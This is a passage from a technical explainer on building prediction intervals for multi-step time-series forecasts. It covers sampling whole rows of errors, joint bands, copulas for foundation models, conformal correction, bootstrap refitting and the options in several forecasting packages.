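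*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. Continuous distributions for the separate horizons are always consistent with more than one joint distribution, and these joint distributions give different probabilities for events that depend on the path. Suppose a firm runs short if demand exceeds its 90% quantile in either of two months. The chance of a shortage is 19% if the months are independent, but only 10% if demand always falls at the same quantile in both months. More accurate forecasts for each month would not show which figure is right.

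### Drawing every horizon's error from one origin

A forecaster can recover the dependence by storing past errors in rows, with one row for each origin and one column for each horizon. Each draw then takes a whole row. In the 0.8 example, the forecasts are 8 and 6.4, and there are four kinds of row:

| Error at step one | Error at step two | Simulated path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.8 | 7, then 4.6 | 11.6 |
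| −1 | +0.2 | 7, then 6.6 | 13.6 |
| +1 | −0.2 | 9, then 6.2 | 15.2 |
| +1 | +1.8 | 9, then 8.2 | 17.2 |

These are exactly the iterative model's paths, and the totals have the correct standard deviation of 2.06. Ratios work the same way, with each row of ratios multiplying the row of forecasts.

Each row must contain errors from the same forecast origin, not the same target date. The two are easy to confuse if a database lists all forecasts for August together. The one-month forecast for August comes from July and the two-month forecast from June. Their errors both contain August's one-month error in full, so their correlation is 0.78 instead of the 0.625 between errors from the same origin. Drawing them as a pair would raise the standard deviation of the total to 2.15.

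Only origins with outcomes at every horizon provide complete rows, so the longest horizon limits the size of the pool. With 49 rows, the forecaster has only 49 possible paths, and many of them consist largely of the same monthly errors. The earlier method of joining shorter blocks of errors produces more varied paths but loses the dependence between blocks.

Victoria's Economic Bulletin applies a similar idea to averages of iterative and direct forecasts. One example combines two monthly models with a direct model for the three-month total. The forecaster draws one quarterly residual for the direct model and takes the monthly models' residuals from the same three months. If that quarter was unusually bad, all the models get errors from it. The method then divides the simulated quarterly total equally among the months, so the direct model adds nothing to the pattern within the quarter.

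### Forecasting the total directly

If the forecaster only needs the total, a direct model can predict it without first producing a path. The model uses the total as its outcome variable, and the forecaster collects the errors from past forecasts of the total and draws one. The direct models in Victoria's Economic Bulletin work this way.

In the 0.8 example, the forecast of the two-step total is (0.8 + 0.64) × 10 = 14.4. Its error is 1.8 times the first one-step error plus the second, which gives −2.8, −0.8, +0.8 or +2.8. Adding these errors to the forecast gives samples of 11.6, 13.6, 15.2 and 17.2, as before.

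This approach avoids any assumption about how to combine the two steps, but the forecaster needs a separate model for each new question. An interval for the total doesn't show the range for the highest month or for the date when stock will run out. Separately fitted models may also give inconsistent forecasts, such as a quarterly forecast that differs from the sum of the monthly ones. If the forecaster calculates a three-month total every month, the errors overlap, just as they do for a three-month horizon.

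### A band for the whole path

Sometimes the forecaster wants a range that contains every value on the path with a stated probability. Separate 95% intervals do not achieve this, as Chatfield warned. Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, note that the probability that all H values fall inside their intervals is between 1 − 0.05H (or zero, if that is negative) and 95%. For twelve months, this probability is between 40% and 95%.

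The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a miss equally among the twelve months, giving each a 99.6% interval. If these intervals are accurate, the whole path has at least a 95% chance of staying within them. But each tail then has a probability of about 1 in 480, which is too small to estimate from a pool of 49 errors. The band is also too wide when errors move together. In the extreme case where all twelve normal errors are the same number of standard deviations from zero, 1.96 standard deviations would be enough, but Bonferroni uses 2.87.

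Wolf and Wunderli instead use the largest error on each simulated path:

1. Simulate a set of forecast errors for all H horizons.
2. Divide each error by the estimated standard deviation for its horizon.
3. Record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and find the 95% quantile of the recorded values, d.
5. Set the band at each horizon to ŷ_h ± dσ_h.

They simulate the errors by generating artificial series and refitting the forecasting model to each one. A forecaster with a long archive of recorded errors could draw rows from it instead. In the 0.8 example, the largest standardised errors in the four rows are 1.41, 1, 1 and 1.41. A band with d = 1 runs from 7 to 9 at step one and from 5.12 to 7.68 at step two, and it contains two of the four paths. With d = 1.41, the band contains all four.

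For a long horizon, the forecaster may accept a few misses and replace the largest value in step 3 with the third largest. This gives a narrower band, which has a 95% chance of containing at least 22 of 24 monthly values. Wolf and Wunderli prove that the method reaches the intended coverage as the series gets longer, if the distribution of the simulated errors approaches the true one. If the forecaster reuses the original coefficients instead of refitting, the simulated errors are generally too small.

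He and Yang also calibrate a region on errors from the same origin, but they average the squared standardised errors over all horizons instead of taking the largest. The region includes any path whose average is below a quantile of past averages, weighted towards cases that resemble the current one. A path can therefore have one large error and stay in the region if its other errors are small. The region is useful for judging the path as a whole, but it doesn't give separate upper and lower limits for each month. Converting it into such limits makes it larger.

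### Models that forecast all horizons at once

Some recent forecasting methods replace the separate direct models with one neural network that forecasts all horizons together. Many of these networks are time-series foundation models, which developers train once on a large collection of series and forecasters then apply to new ones. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto-2.0 among the leading examples. All three produce quantiles for each date in a single pass, so they do not provide a path, even though one network makes all the forecasts. The original Chronos simulated paths, but according to Perez-Diaz and colleagues, its developers switched to quantiles in later versions and reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts.

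A forecaster can still get paths from such a model by feeding simulated values back into it iteratively. But 1,000 paths over 24 steps could require 24,000 runs of a large network. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, avoid this with a copula, a rule for linking separate distributions without changing them. They draw correlated normal values, one for each date, and convert each into a probability, which determines the quantile the path uses at that date. For example, if the normal values for July and August are 0.5 and 1.0, the path uses the 69% quantile for July and the 84% quantile for August.

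Baron and colleagues set the correlation between dates i and j to ρ^|i−j|, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values in the series' history. This only approximates the correlation between forecast errors. In the 0.8 model, ρ is 0.8, but the errors at steps one and two have a correlation of 0.625. The copula would give a standard deviation of about 2.17 for the two-step total, which is slightly above the true 2.06 but much closer than the figure from independent draws would be. The mismatch shrinks at later steps, where the correlation between neighbouring errors approaches 0.8.

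Tests of the method used three foundation models on several collections of business and economic series, with ten paths per series. Its paths were generally about as realistic as those made by feeding values back into the model, or more realistic, and on daily data it was 4 to 100 times faster. The separate forecasts for distant dates were also often more accurate, probably because early errors could not build up.

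In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the links between dates by giving every method the same sample values for each date and changing only how the values combined into paths. Across 14 tasks and three foundation models, a copula like the one above improved a score based on differences between dates by about 20% compared with independent combinations, but improved a broader score for the whole path by less than 3%. Assuming a fixed, high correlation worked almost as well as estimating one from each series.

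They also tested a method based on the Schaake shuffle, which weather forecasters use to copy the ordering of past data. If a past stretch had the highest July value and the third-highest August value among the selected stretches, one path gets the highest July sample and the third-highest August sample. This improved the score for differences between dates by 18% to 20%. Both approaches assume the future will have the same kind of dependence as the past. The test did not measure whether the paths led to better decisions.

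Yao and colleagues' model, PathFM, generates complete paths by transforming random noise. They compared it with other models on 94 tasks, scoring forecasts of totals, maximum values and the date when a series first crosses a threshold. For models that produce only quantiles, they tried several ways of linking the forecasts for different dates and reported the best. PathFM had the highest skill score, 0.546, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.545. Good separate distributions with a simple link can therefore perform nearly as well as a model that learns whole paths, although choosing the best link after the test favoured the quantile models.

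A forecaster can also run a foundation model from past origins and draw complete rows of its errors, as with any direct model, but it is difficult to find data that the model was not trained on. TimesFM's training data, for example, included one of the collections that Baron and colleagues used. This overlap matters little when comparing two ways of making paths from the same model, but errors on such data may be too small to use in an interval.

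## When can the sampling be skipped and error quantiles added to the forecast?

If every sample for a date starts from the same point forecast, the forecaster can skip the random draws and add the quantiles of the past errors to the forecast. The p-quantile of a distribution is the smallest value with at least a share p of the distribution at or below it. With ŷ fixed, a sample ŷ + e is at or below some value x exactly when e is at or below x − ŷ, so

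$$P(\hat{y} + e \le x) = P(e \le x - \hat{y}).$$

The right-hand side first reaches p when x − ŷ equals the p-quantile of e. Therefore

$$Q_p(\hat{y} + e) = \hat{y} + Q_p(e).$$

In the five-pair record used earlier, the 10% and 90% quantiles of the errors are −15 and 12. Adding them to the forecast of 300 gives 285 to 312, the same interval that 1,000 draws gave.

The same argument works for ratios if ŷ is positive, because ŷu ≤ x exactly when u ≤ x/ŷ. The p-quantile of the samples is then ŷ times the p-quantile of the ratios. If ŷ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the upper quantile of the ratios sets the lower end of the interval. For example, if a firm forecasts a profit of −200 and the 10% and 90% quantiles of its ratios are 0.9 and 1.2, the 80% interval runs from −240 to −180. If the forecast is zero, every sample is zero and the interval has no width.

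### The noise from drawing

Random draws only approximate a quantile that the forecaster could read off the pool. With B draws, the share of the pool's distribution below the estimated p-quantile varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/B}.$$

With 250 draws, the estimate of the 5% quantile has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so it typically falls between the 3.6% and 6.4% quantiles. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 100 units, that end of the interval moves by about 13 units between runs. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

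When the pool is small, sampling noise can move the ends of the interval from one error to the next. One of the firm's ten sales errors was −60, so it appears about 100 times in 1,000 draws. For the forecast of 970, the lower end of the interval is the 100th smallest sample. This is 910 in the roughly half of runs where the −60 error appears at least 100 times, and 920 in the others. The upper end switches between 1,030 and 1,080 in the same way.

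Even without the draws, the quantiles are uncertain when there are few past errors. With 60 independent errors, the probability of an error falling below the pool's 5% quantile has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, twice the standard deviation that comes from using 250 draws.

### When the shortcut fails

Adding error quantiles directly to the forecast gives the right interval only if the errors come from the same horizon as the forecast and their distribution does not depend on current conditions. Each interval must also cover a single horizon, the fitted model must stay fixed, and no nonlinear step can follow.

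Using errors from the wrong horizon can make an interval far too narrow. Suppose a forecaster makes a naïve forecast of a random walk twelve steps ahead and adds the quantiles of one-step errors. The standard deviation of twelve-step errors is √12, or about 3.46, times that of one-step errors. If the errors are normal, the intended 95% interval contains only about 43% of outcomes.

Suppose that normal errors have a standard deviation of 10 in calm months and 30 in volatile ones, and that both kinds of month are equally common. An 80% interval based on the pooled errors from all months extends about 26 units on either side of the forecast. It contains 99% of outcomes in calm months and 61% in volatile ones. Drawing at random from the same pool would not help, because the draws would have the same mixture of errors. If the forecaster knows which kind of month is coming, using a separate pool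 of errors for each kind solves the problem.

Quantiles for separate dates cannot be added to get a quantile for their total, as in the earlier example of two-month totals. Refitting the model for each sample, to allow for uncertainty about its coefficients, causes a similar problem because the forecast then varies as well as the error. Suppose the forecasts and errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Adding only the error quantiles to the original forecast gives a nominal 80% interval that covers 69% of outcomes. Adding the quantiles of both implies a standard deviation of 7, and the interval covers 93%.

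Some later calculations preserve quantiles, such as converting from logs or capping sales at a warehouse's capacity, but others do not. Suppose a firm stocks 300 units and wants to know how far sales will be from that figure. The five additive samples are 285, 296, 300, 304 and 312. The median sample, 300, is 0 units from the stock, but the median distance is 4 units.

Even here, the firm can calculate the distance for each of the five samples and take quantiles of the results, without random draws. It needs random draws only when there are too many combinations of errors to list, as with most multi-step paths.

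### One-step errors and h-step errors

A forecaster can skip the sampling with an iterative model if the errors come from complete h-step forecasts. In the earlier sales example, the firm iterates its model twice to get an August forecast of 979. To collect the errors, it does the same from each past origin, using only the data available then, and subtracts the two-month forecast from the outcome. It can then add the quantiles of these errors to 979 without simulating July. The same method works for a direct model or an expert's point forecast.

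The firm cannot use its one-step errors in this way because they leave out the part of the first month's error that carries into the second, as in the 0.8 example. If the one-step errors are independent and normal, an interval built from them to cover 80% of outcomes would cover only about 71%.

Simulation keeps its earlier advantage when the spread of the errors depends on the latest values and the model captures this correctly.

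### Why the forecasting model can be wrong

Lee and Scholtes prove that adding h-step error quantiles to the forecast works in large samples for any forecasting method that uses a fixed number of recent observations. If each forecast uses a window of w observations, a history of n observations gives n − h − w + 1 h-step errors. With 120 months of data and 30-month windows, there are 90 errors for one-month-ahead forecasts and 81 for ten-month-ahead forecasts.

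The theorem requires the data to be stationary, meaning that the probabilities governing any stretch of data stay the same over time, and ergodic, meaning that averages over a single long history approach the true averages. The error distribution must also be smooth around the quantile, with a positive and finite density. Then the quantiles of the recorded errors converge to the true quantiles as the record grows.

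The proof does not require a correct model. Each error is the same function of a finite stretch of data, namely the observations in the window and the later outcome, so the errors are stationary and ergodic like the data. The share of past errors below a value c is an average, so it approaches the probability that a new error will be below c. Since this holds for values of c on both sides of the true quantile, the estimated quantile approaches the true one, even when the errors overlap. If the model is biased, its errors are not centred on zero, and their quantiles shift the interval to compensate.

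Lee and Scholtes require a fixed window because a model's coefficients become more accurate as its training data grow. With a growing window, the early errors come from a less accurate model than the one making the new forecast. But fixing the window can do more harm than good, because the forecast then uses less data. In the earlier example of sales that scatter around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 100 units, a forecast from the latest 30 months has an error standard deviation of 101.7. A forecast from all 120 months reduces this to 100.4, and pooling the errors from growing windows of 30 to 119 months would give an estimate of about 100.8. The growing window breaks the theorem's assumption, but here it gives a better forecast and overstates the spread by only 0.4%. The differences can be larger for models with many coefficients.

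Stationarity is a stronger requirement. It rules out sales that rise every year or peak every December, so Lee and Scholtes advise removing trends and seasonal patterns first.

### Simulations and exchange rates

Lee and Scholtes tested the method on artificial series of 120 observations, using 30-observation windows. They compared it with formula intervals, which assume that the fitted model is correct and its errors are normal. For each design, they generated 1,000 series and compared each series' intervals with 1,000 simulated outcomes. The table gives the coverage of 80% intervals for some of the designs. In the "0.85 series", each value is 0.85 times the previous one plus an error.

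| True series | Forecasting model | Formula, 1 step | Error quantiles, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Error quantiles, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 series, normal errors | Correct form | 78.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| 0.85 series, skewed errors | Correct form | 89.1% | 78.1% | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| 0.85 series, normal errors | Random walk | 79.6% | 78.2% | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| Random walk, normal errors | Same form as the 0.85 series | 78.3% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
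| 0.85 series, normal errors | Correct form, with 1 added to every forecast | 59.5% | 78.2% | 68.7% | 74.1% |

The formula did slightly better when the model had the right form and the errors were normal. In the other designs, its coverage ranged from 59.5% to 91.6%, while that of the error quantiles stayed between 71.2% and 78.2%. The error quantiles had their lowest coverage on the random-walk series, which is not stationary, so the theorem does not apply to it.

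A forecaster could realistically choose the wrong model, since a standard statistical test failed to reject a random walk for about 70% of the 0.85 series. The spread levels off for these series, as in the 0.8 example, but keeps growing for a random walk.

Economists have the same difficulty with real exchange rates, which adjust currency values for differences in price levels. Some think these rates return to a long-run level, and others think they follow a random walk. Lee and Scholtes forecast nine monthly rates against the US dollar with both kinds of model. They built each interval from a 120-month window of data and moved the window forward one month at a time, which gave 183 or 317 intervals per currency at each horizon.

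The choice of model had little effect on the coverage of the error-quantile intervals but a large effect on that of the formula intervals, especially at longer horizons. One month ahead, the two methods had similar coverage. With the model that returns to a long-run level, 80% error-quantile intervals covered 76% to 84% of outcomes, depending on the currency, and 80% formula intervals covered 76% to 83%.

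Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons of up to ten steps, and found that windows of 20 to 30 observations worked well for that sample size. A longer window gives the model more data but leaves fewer errors for the pool. Even with 120 observations, the ten-step intervals in the table cover 4 to 9 percentage points less than intended, so 120 looks like a bare minimum.

### Correct only on average

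The theorem guarantees the right coverage on average over all conditions, but not for those at a particular origin. Consider a naïve forecast of the 0.8 series used earlier, with normal one-step errors of standard deviation 1. The forecast repeats the latest value, although the series tends to move a fifth of the way back to zero at each step. Over a long record, the forecast errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.05, so an 80% interval extends 1.35 units on either side of the forecast.

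If the latest value is 3, the interval runs from 1.65 to 4.35, but outcomes are centred on 2.4. About 23% of them fall below the interval and 3% above it. After a value of −3, the pattern reverses. Coverage averages 80% over all starting values, but a firm that relied on this interval at a peak would badly underestimate the chance of a fall.

A better forecasting model can solve this. Lee and Scholtes show that the method can also give the right coverage for each set of conditions if the model has the right form for the expected outcome and the remaining errors do not depend on the predictors. But the method then loses much of its appeal, because the forecaster again has to get the model right. Lee and Scholtes also found some evidence of the problem in the exchange rates. They tested the one-month intervals at ten stated probabilities, using a test that checks both coverage and whether misses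 cluster. The test rejected the error-quantile intervals in a few cases, all for Canada.

### Small pools

If the forecaster uses ordinary quantiles of a small pool of past errors, even the average coverage is too low. Suppose there are 20 past errors and the new error is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the 21 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, as Randahl and colleagues explain. It falls outside the range of the past errors only if it is the smallest or largest, so the range covers it with probability 19/21, or 90.5%.

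More generally, the interval from the r-th to the s-th smallest of n errors covers a new error with probability (s − r)/(n + 1), if there are no ties. The firm's 80% interval from ten errors ran from 920 to 1,030, the samples from the second and ninth smallest errors, so its expected coverage is only 7/11, or 64%. The full range, from 910 to 1,080, has an expected coverage of 9/11, or 82%.

These figures are averages over many possible pools. If the errors are independent, the true coverage of the range of 20 errors varies from pool to pool with a standard deviation of about 6 points. One forecaster's range may cover 97% of future errors and another's 84%.

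Conformal prediction corrects for the size of the pool by choosing a slightly higher rank. For an interval with a permitted miss rate of α, it sorts the n absolute errors and uses the one with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% interval and 20 errors, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 18.9, so the forecaster adds and subtracts the 19th smallest absolute error. This covers a new error with probability 19/21. Without the correction, the forecaster would use the 18th smallest, for a probability of 18/21, or 85.7%. For a 99% interval, the formula asks for the 21st smallest of 20 errors. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, follow the usual convention of making the interval infinite in this case.

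To allow for skewed errors, the forecaster can apply the correction to each tail separately. Gangwar and colleagues do this in their solar and wind forecasts, with half of the permitted miss rate in each tail. The method needs at least 19 errors for a finite 90% interval, 39 for a 95% interval and 199 for a 99% interval. When a group, such as one hour of the day, has fewer than 30 errors, they use the pooled errors from all groups. A group with 30 errors has enough for a 90% interval but too few for a 95% one.

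In the tests by Lee and Scholtes, the rank correction would not have removed most of the coverage shortfall at ten steps. Their 80% intervals ran from the 9th to the 73rd smallest of 81 errors, which would give an expected coverage of 64/82, or 78%, if the errors were exchangeable. Actual coverage was 71% to 76% in the designs shown.

### Errors that depend on each other

Errors close together in time often resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable. In an extreme case, 20 errors could be four runs of five equal values. The pool then contains only four independent values, and their range covers a new independent error with probability 3/5, instead of the 19/21 expected from 20 independent errors. A rank correction based on 20 separate errors would not account for this.

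Conformal prediction nevertheless often works well on time series, and Barber and Pananjady try to explain why. In their simulation, each error is the sum of the latest t + 1 independent shocks, so errors up to t steps apart are correlated. The forecaster knows the true forecasting function and builds a 90% interval from n past errors. Coverage is correct when t is zero and otherwise falls short by an amount roughly proportional to t/n.

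They then prove a bound of this kind for stationary series whose dependence fades over time, including when the model forecasts from recent observations. The proof compares the series with a version in which blocks of data have been swapped. If the dependence is short-range, deleting a few observations between the blocks makes the two versions nearly indistinguishable, so the new error can be swapped with an old one with almost no effect. Under this bound, doubling the size of the pool halves the possible loss of coverage. An earlier bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the pool size, so doubling the pool reduces it by only 29%. Neither bound protects coverage when forecast errors have permanently grown.

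### Adjusting the interval after each miss

*Leave a Window Out* (2026) distinguishes methods that work on a fixed batch of data from online methods, which update their intervals as outcomes arrive and so can respond when errors grow. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (2024) extends one online method to several horizons. The original method raises the interval's stated probability when outcomes fall outside the interval too often and lowers it when they do so too rarely.

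Wang and Hyndman adjust the distance between the forecast and each end of the interval. In its simplest form, their rule for one end is

$$q_{\text{new}} = q_{\text{old}} + \eta(\text{miss} - \alpha),$$

where q is the distance, η sets the size of the adjustment, α is the permitted miss rate for that end, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell beyond the end and 0 otherwise. With η = 10 units and α = 10%, each miss moves the end 9 units outwards and each success moves it 1 unit inwards. One miss in every ten forecasts leaves the distance unchanged. If misses are more common, the interval widens.

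At a twelve-month horizon, each outcome is known only a year after the forecast, so if errors suddenly grow, the intervals may be too narrow for up to a year of further forecasts. Wang and Hyndman's full method also tracks the accumulated excess of misses and predicts the next error from the dependence described earlier. They prove that, if the errors and the adjustment rule meet certain conditions, long-run coverage at each horizon is at least the stated probability, however the data change. *conformalForecast* explains that predicting the errors serves to make the intervals more efficient and does not strengthen this guarantee.

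The guarantee is for average coverage over time. An interval that contained every outcome in four years out of five and none in the fifth would have 80% coverage, but it would be of little use. The guarantee also does not apply to the whole path at once.

Another multi-step method, by Stankeviciute and colleagues, uses the Bonferroni correction to cover all horizons together. According to Wang and Hyndman, its guarantee requires exchangeable series. Exchangeability might be a reasonable assumption for the records of many similar patients, where each patient provides one series, but it does not follow for overlapping windows of a single series.

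### What three software packages calculate

Forecasting packages use similar names for different calculations. In the Python package sktime, *ConformalIntervals* adds prediction intervals to any forecasting model. Its default method, "empirical", skips the sampling. It forecasts from successive past windows, collects the signed errors separately for each horizon, and adds their quantiles to the new forecast. For a series of 120 observations, the default initial window is only 12 observations, shorter than the windows Lee and Scholtes found to work well.

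The R package smooth offers both approaches. Its "empirical" option takes quantiles of multi-step errors, and its "simulated" option generates paths. The multi-step errors come from a model already fitted to the series, so they are residuals and may be too small. The package has a separate setting for totals over several periods, and its "complete" option refits the model to allow for uncertainty about the coefficients. Totals and coefficient uncertainty are two of the cases where error quantiles for single dates are not enough.

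skforecast (2026), which reached version 0.22.0 in April, offers bootstrapping and conformal prediction for its machine-learning models. For a recursive model, bootstrapping draws one-step errors and feeds the simulated values forward. The examples in skforecast's guide to prediction intervals use 250 draws. The guide also lists bootstrapping for direct models, where a single draw per sample only adds noise to a quantile that the software could calculate exactly. The documentation for version 0.8.0 of skforecast describes separate residuals for each horizon's model. Users of later versions should check that this is still the case, because a combined pool would mix horizons.

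| Package and option | Errors | Random draws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sktime, "empirical" | Signed h-step errors from past windows | None | Error quantiles added to the forecast |
| smooth, "empirical" | Multi-step residuals | None | Error quantiles added to the forecast |
| smooth, "simulated" | Generated by the fitted model | 1,000 paths by default | Quantiles of the simulated values |
| skforecast, bootstrapping, recursive model | One-step residuals, or errors that the user supplies | 250 paths in the guide | Quantiles of the simulated values |
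| skforecast, conformal | Stored residuals, or errors that the user supplies | None | A conformal margin around the forecast |

The guide's conformal example is seriously flawed because it forecasts ten steps ahead with a recursive model but takes its errors from the training residuals, which are one-step errors. The package can group these errors by predicted value, but they are still one-step errors.

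Supplying out-of-sample errors can instead make the intervals too wide. The guide pools the errors from forecasts one to ten steps ahead, and the bootstrap draws from this pool at every step. For a random walk, the average error variance over those ten horizons is 5.5 times the one-step variance. The simulated paths therefore have 5.5 times the correct variance at every step, and the intervals are about 2.3 times as wide as they should be.

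An older example in skforecast's *Probabilistic forecasting* shows that such a mistake is hard to spot from coverage alone. It forecasts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., up to 24 hours ahead. With training residuals, the 80% intervals covered 62.6% of outcomes. Pooling errors from all 24 horizons raised coverage to 75.5% but made the intervals 3.5 times as wide on average. The first hour's interval, for a forecast of 70 rentals, changed from 56–85 to 35–195. The guide attributes the poorly placed width to errors that depend on the size of the forecast. Mixing the horizons probably contributed too, especially in the first hour, when no earlier errors have built up.

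The "empirical_residual" option in sktime also needs checking before use. According to the documentation, it extends the interval either side of the forecast by the (1 − coverage)/2 quantile of the absolute errors. An 80% interval needs the 80% quantile, but this formula gives the 10% quantile, so the interval would contain only about 10% of the past errors.

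## Why are the intervals often too narrow, and what corrects them?

In practice, 95% intervals usually miss more than 5% of outcomes. Chatfield gives five possible reasons:

- The errors are not normal, or a few outliers distort their apparent distribution.
- The model uses other variables, such as the weather, that the forecaster must also forecast.
- The forecaster has chosen the wrong model.
- The model is right, but the forecaster has to estimate its coefficients.
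- The process behind the data changes.

Drawing from residuals also has the problem, described earlier, that residuals tend to be too small. Resampling corrects the first cause on the list if the pool is large enough to show the tails. Some of the other causes need different corrections, and the rest have none.

Intervals that ignore errors in forecasting other variables are the easiest to fix. Suppose a firm's sales rise by 5 units per degree, and its temperature forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The temperature errors alone then cause sales errors with a standard deviation of 15 units. If the other sales errors have a standard deviation of 20, the total is √(20² + 15²) = 25. A 95% interval built from tests that used actual temperatures would then cover only 88% of outcomes. The firm should build its pool of errors from tests that use the temperature forecasts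 available when each sales forecast would have been made.

### Small residuals and estimated coefficients

A regression with 20 observations and 5 coefficients shows how much these two causes matter. Let σ² be the variance of the true errors. If the forecaster fits the model by least squares, which minimises the squared residuals, their average variance is only

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{20}\right) = 0.75\,\sigma^2.$$

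The forecast error for a new outcome has a variance of about 1.25σ², with σ² from the outcome's own error and about (5/20)σ² from errors in the coefficients. A 95% normal interval based on the residuals, whose variance is 0.75σ², extends 1.96√0.75 σ = 1.70σ either side of the forecast. That is only 1.52 standard deviations of the forecast error, so the interval covers about 87% of outcomes.

Small residuals alone would reduce coverage to 91%, and errors in the coefficients alone would reduce it to 92%. Together, they would reduce it to 87%. The estimated spread also varies from sample to sample, which lowers average coverage further, to about 85%. With 200 observations and the same 5 coefficients, the combined effect of small residuals and coefficient errors would give 94.4% coverage instead of 87%.

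Chatfield notes that the effect of estimating coefficients shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. This effect matters most when there are fewer than about 50 observations, many coefficients and long horizons.

In an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values, the effect also depends on the latest value. With 25 observations of the 0.8 series used earlier, the estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.12. If the latest value is 10, the one-step forecast has a standard error of 1.2, which is larger than the next error's standard deviation of 1. If the latest value is 1.67, a typical distance from zero for this series, the forecast's standard error is 0.2.

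### Leave-one-out residuals

To make residuals more like errors on new data, the forecaster can remove one observation, refit the model without it, predict it and record the error. Repeating this for every observation gives a pool of leave-one-out residuals, also called predictive residuals.

In ordinary regression, the leave-one-out residual is e/(1 − leverage), where e is the ordinary residual, so the model does not need refitting. With a leverage of 0.25, a residual of 9 becomes 12. The rescaling described earlier divides by √(1 − leverage) and gives 10.4. That rescaling restores the variance of the true errors but leaves out the errors in the estimated coefficients.

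An autoregression takes more care because each value appears several times in the training data. In the sales model with two past months, June's sales are the outcome in one training case and an input in the next two. In *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression*, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero (2025) therefore omit every case that contains a value before predicting that value.

The forecaster can also allow for errors in the coefficients by simulating new data, refitting the model and forecasting with the new coefficients. The table compares the combinations for the regression with 20 observations. It assumes normal errors and a leverage of 0.25 throughout, and does not include the variation in the estimated spread.

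| Error pool | Coefficients | Variance of simulated errors | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residuals | Fixed | 0.75σ² | 87% |
| Ordinary residuals | Refitted | 0.94σ² | 91% |
| Rescaled residuals | Fixed | 1.00σ² | 92% |
| Rescaled residuals | Refitted | 1.25σ² | 95% |
| Leave-one-out residuals | Fixed | 1.33σ² | 96% |
| Leave-one-out residuals | Refitted | 1.67σ² | 98% |

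Leave-one-out residuals already include the effect of estimating the coefficients, so combining them with refitting counts that effect twice. This makes the intervals only slightly too wide when there are many observations per coefficient. With 200 observations and 5 coefficients, the intervals from the combined method cover 95.3% of future values.

Leave-one-out residuals differ from the out-of-sample errors described earlier because the refitted model uses data from after the omitted observation. These residuals correct for overfitting, but they barely reflect any decline in the model's accuracy over time.

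### Refitting with the latest values held fixed

Refitting an autoregression requires a new simulated history. This history normally ends at different values from the real one, but the forecast must start from the observed values.

Thombs and Schucany (1990) solved this by simulating the history backwards:

1. Fit the usual model, and fit a second one that predicts each value from later values.
2. Start at the actual latest observations and use the backward model, with drawn backward residuals, to simulate the earlier history.
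3. Refit the usual model to this history.
4. Simulate the future from the actual latest observations, using the refitted coefficients and drawn forward residuals.
5. Repeat many times and take quantiles.

In the 0.8 model, the backward coefficient is also 0.8. If the latest value is 10 and the first drawn backward error is −1, the simulated previous value is 7. If the next error is +1, the value before that is 6.6. Every simulated history ends at 10, but each gives a slightly different coefficient.

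Many models cannot run backwards in time. Politis and Wu point out that nonlinear series may have no backward version. Even in a linear autoregression, the backward errors are generally not independent unless the forward errors are normal.

Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, removed the need for a backward model. Their method simulates a history forwards and lets it end anywhere, because its only purpose is to provide new coefficients:

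1. Fit the model, then centre and rescale the residuals.
2. Simulate a complete history forwards with drawn residuals.
3. Refit the model to it and keep only the coefficients.
4. Return to the actual latest observations and simulate the future with these coefficients and new draws.
5. Repeat many times and take quantiles.

Suppose a refit of the 0.8 model gives a coefficient of 0.7. If the latest value is 10, the simulated outcome one step ahead is 7 plus a drawn error, regardless of the value at which the simulated history ended. The method also works for models with moving-average terms, in which past errors affect later values directly. The backward method cannot handle these models because, in theory, it would have to hold the whole history fixed.

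### Resampling the gap between outcome and forecast

When the estimated coefficients are biased, refitting can move the samples further from the truth. Least squares tends to underestimate the coefficient of a persistent series with a short record. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.8, the estimate is 0.7, and the refits average 0.6 because the same bias occurs again. From a latest value of 10, the next outcome should average 8. The forecast is 7, but the samples from the forward method centre on 6.

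Pan and Politis (2016), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions*, use a different construction, based on the gap between a simulated outcome and a simulated forecast:

1. Simulate a history and refit the model, as before.
2. From the actual latest observations, calculate a simulated forecast with the refitted coefficients.
3. From the same observations, simulate an outcome with the original coefficients and drawn errors.
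4. Subtract the simulated forecast from the simulated outcome.
5. Repeat many times and add the quantiles of these gaps to the original forecast.

In the example, the simulated outcomes average 7 and the simulated forecasts average 6, so the average gap is 1. Adding this gap to the original forecast of 7 gives 8, the correct centre. The correction works this well only when refitting reproduces the original bias. Forecasters can also correct the coefficients directly. *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020) credits Clements and Taylor (2001) with improving coverage in this way.

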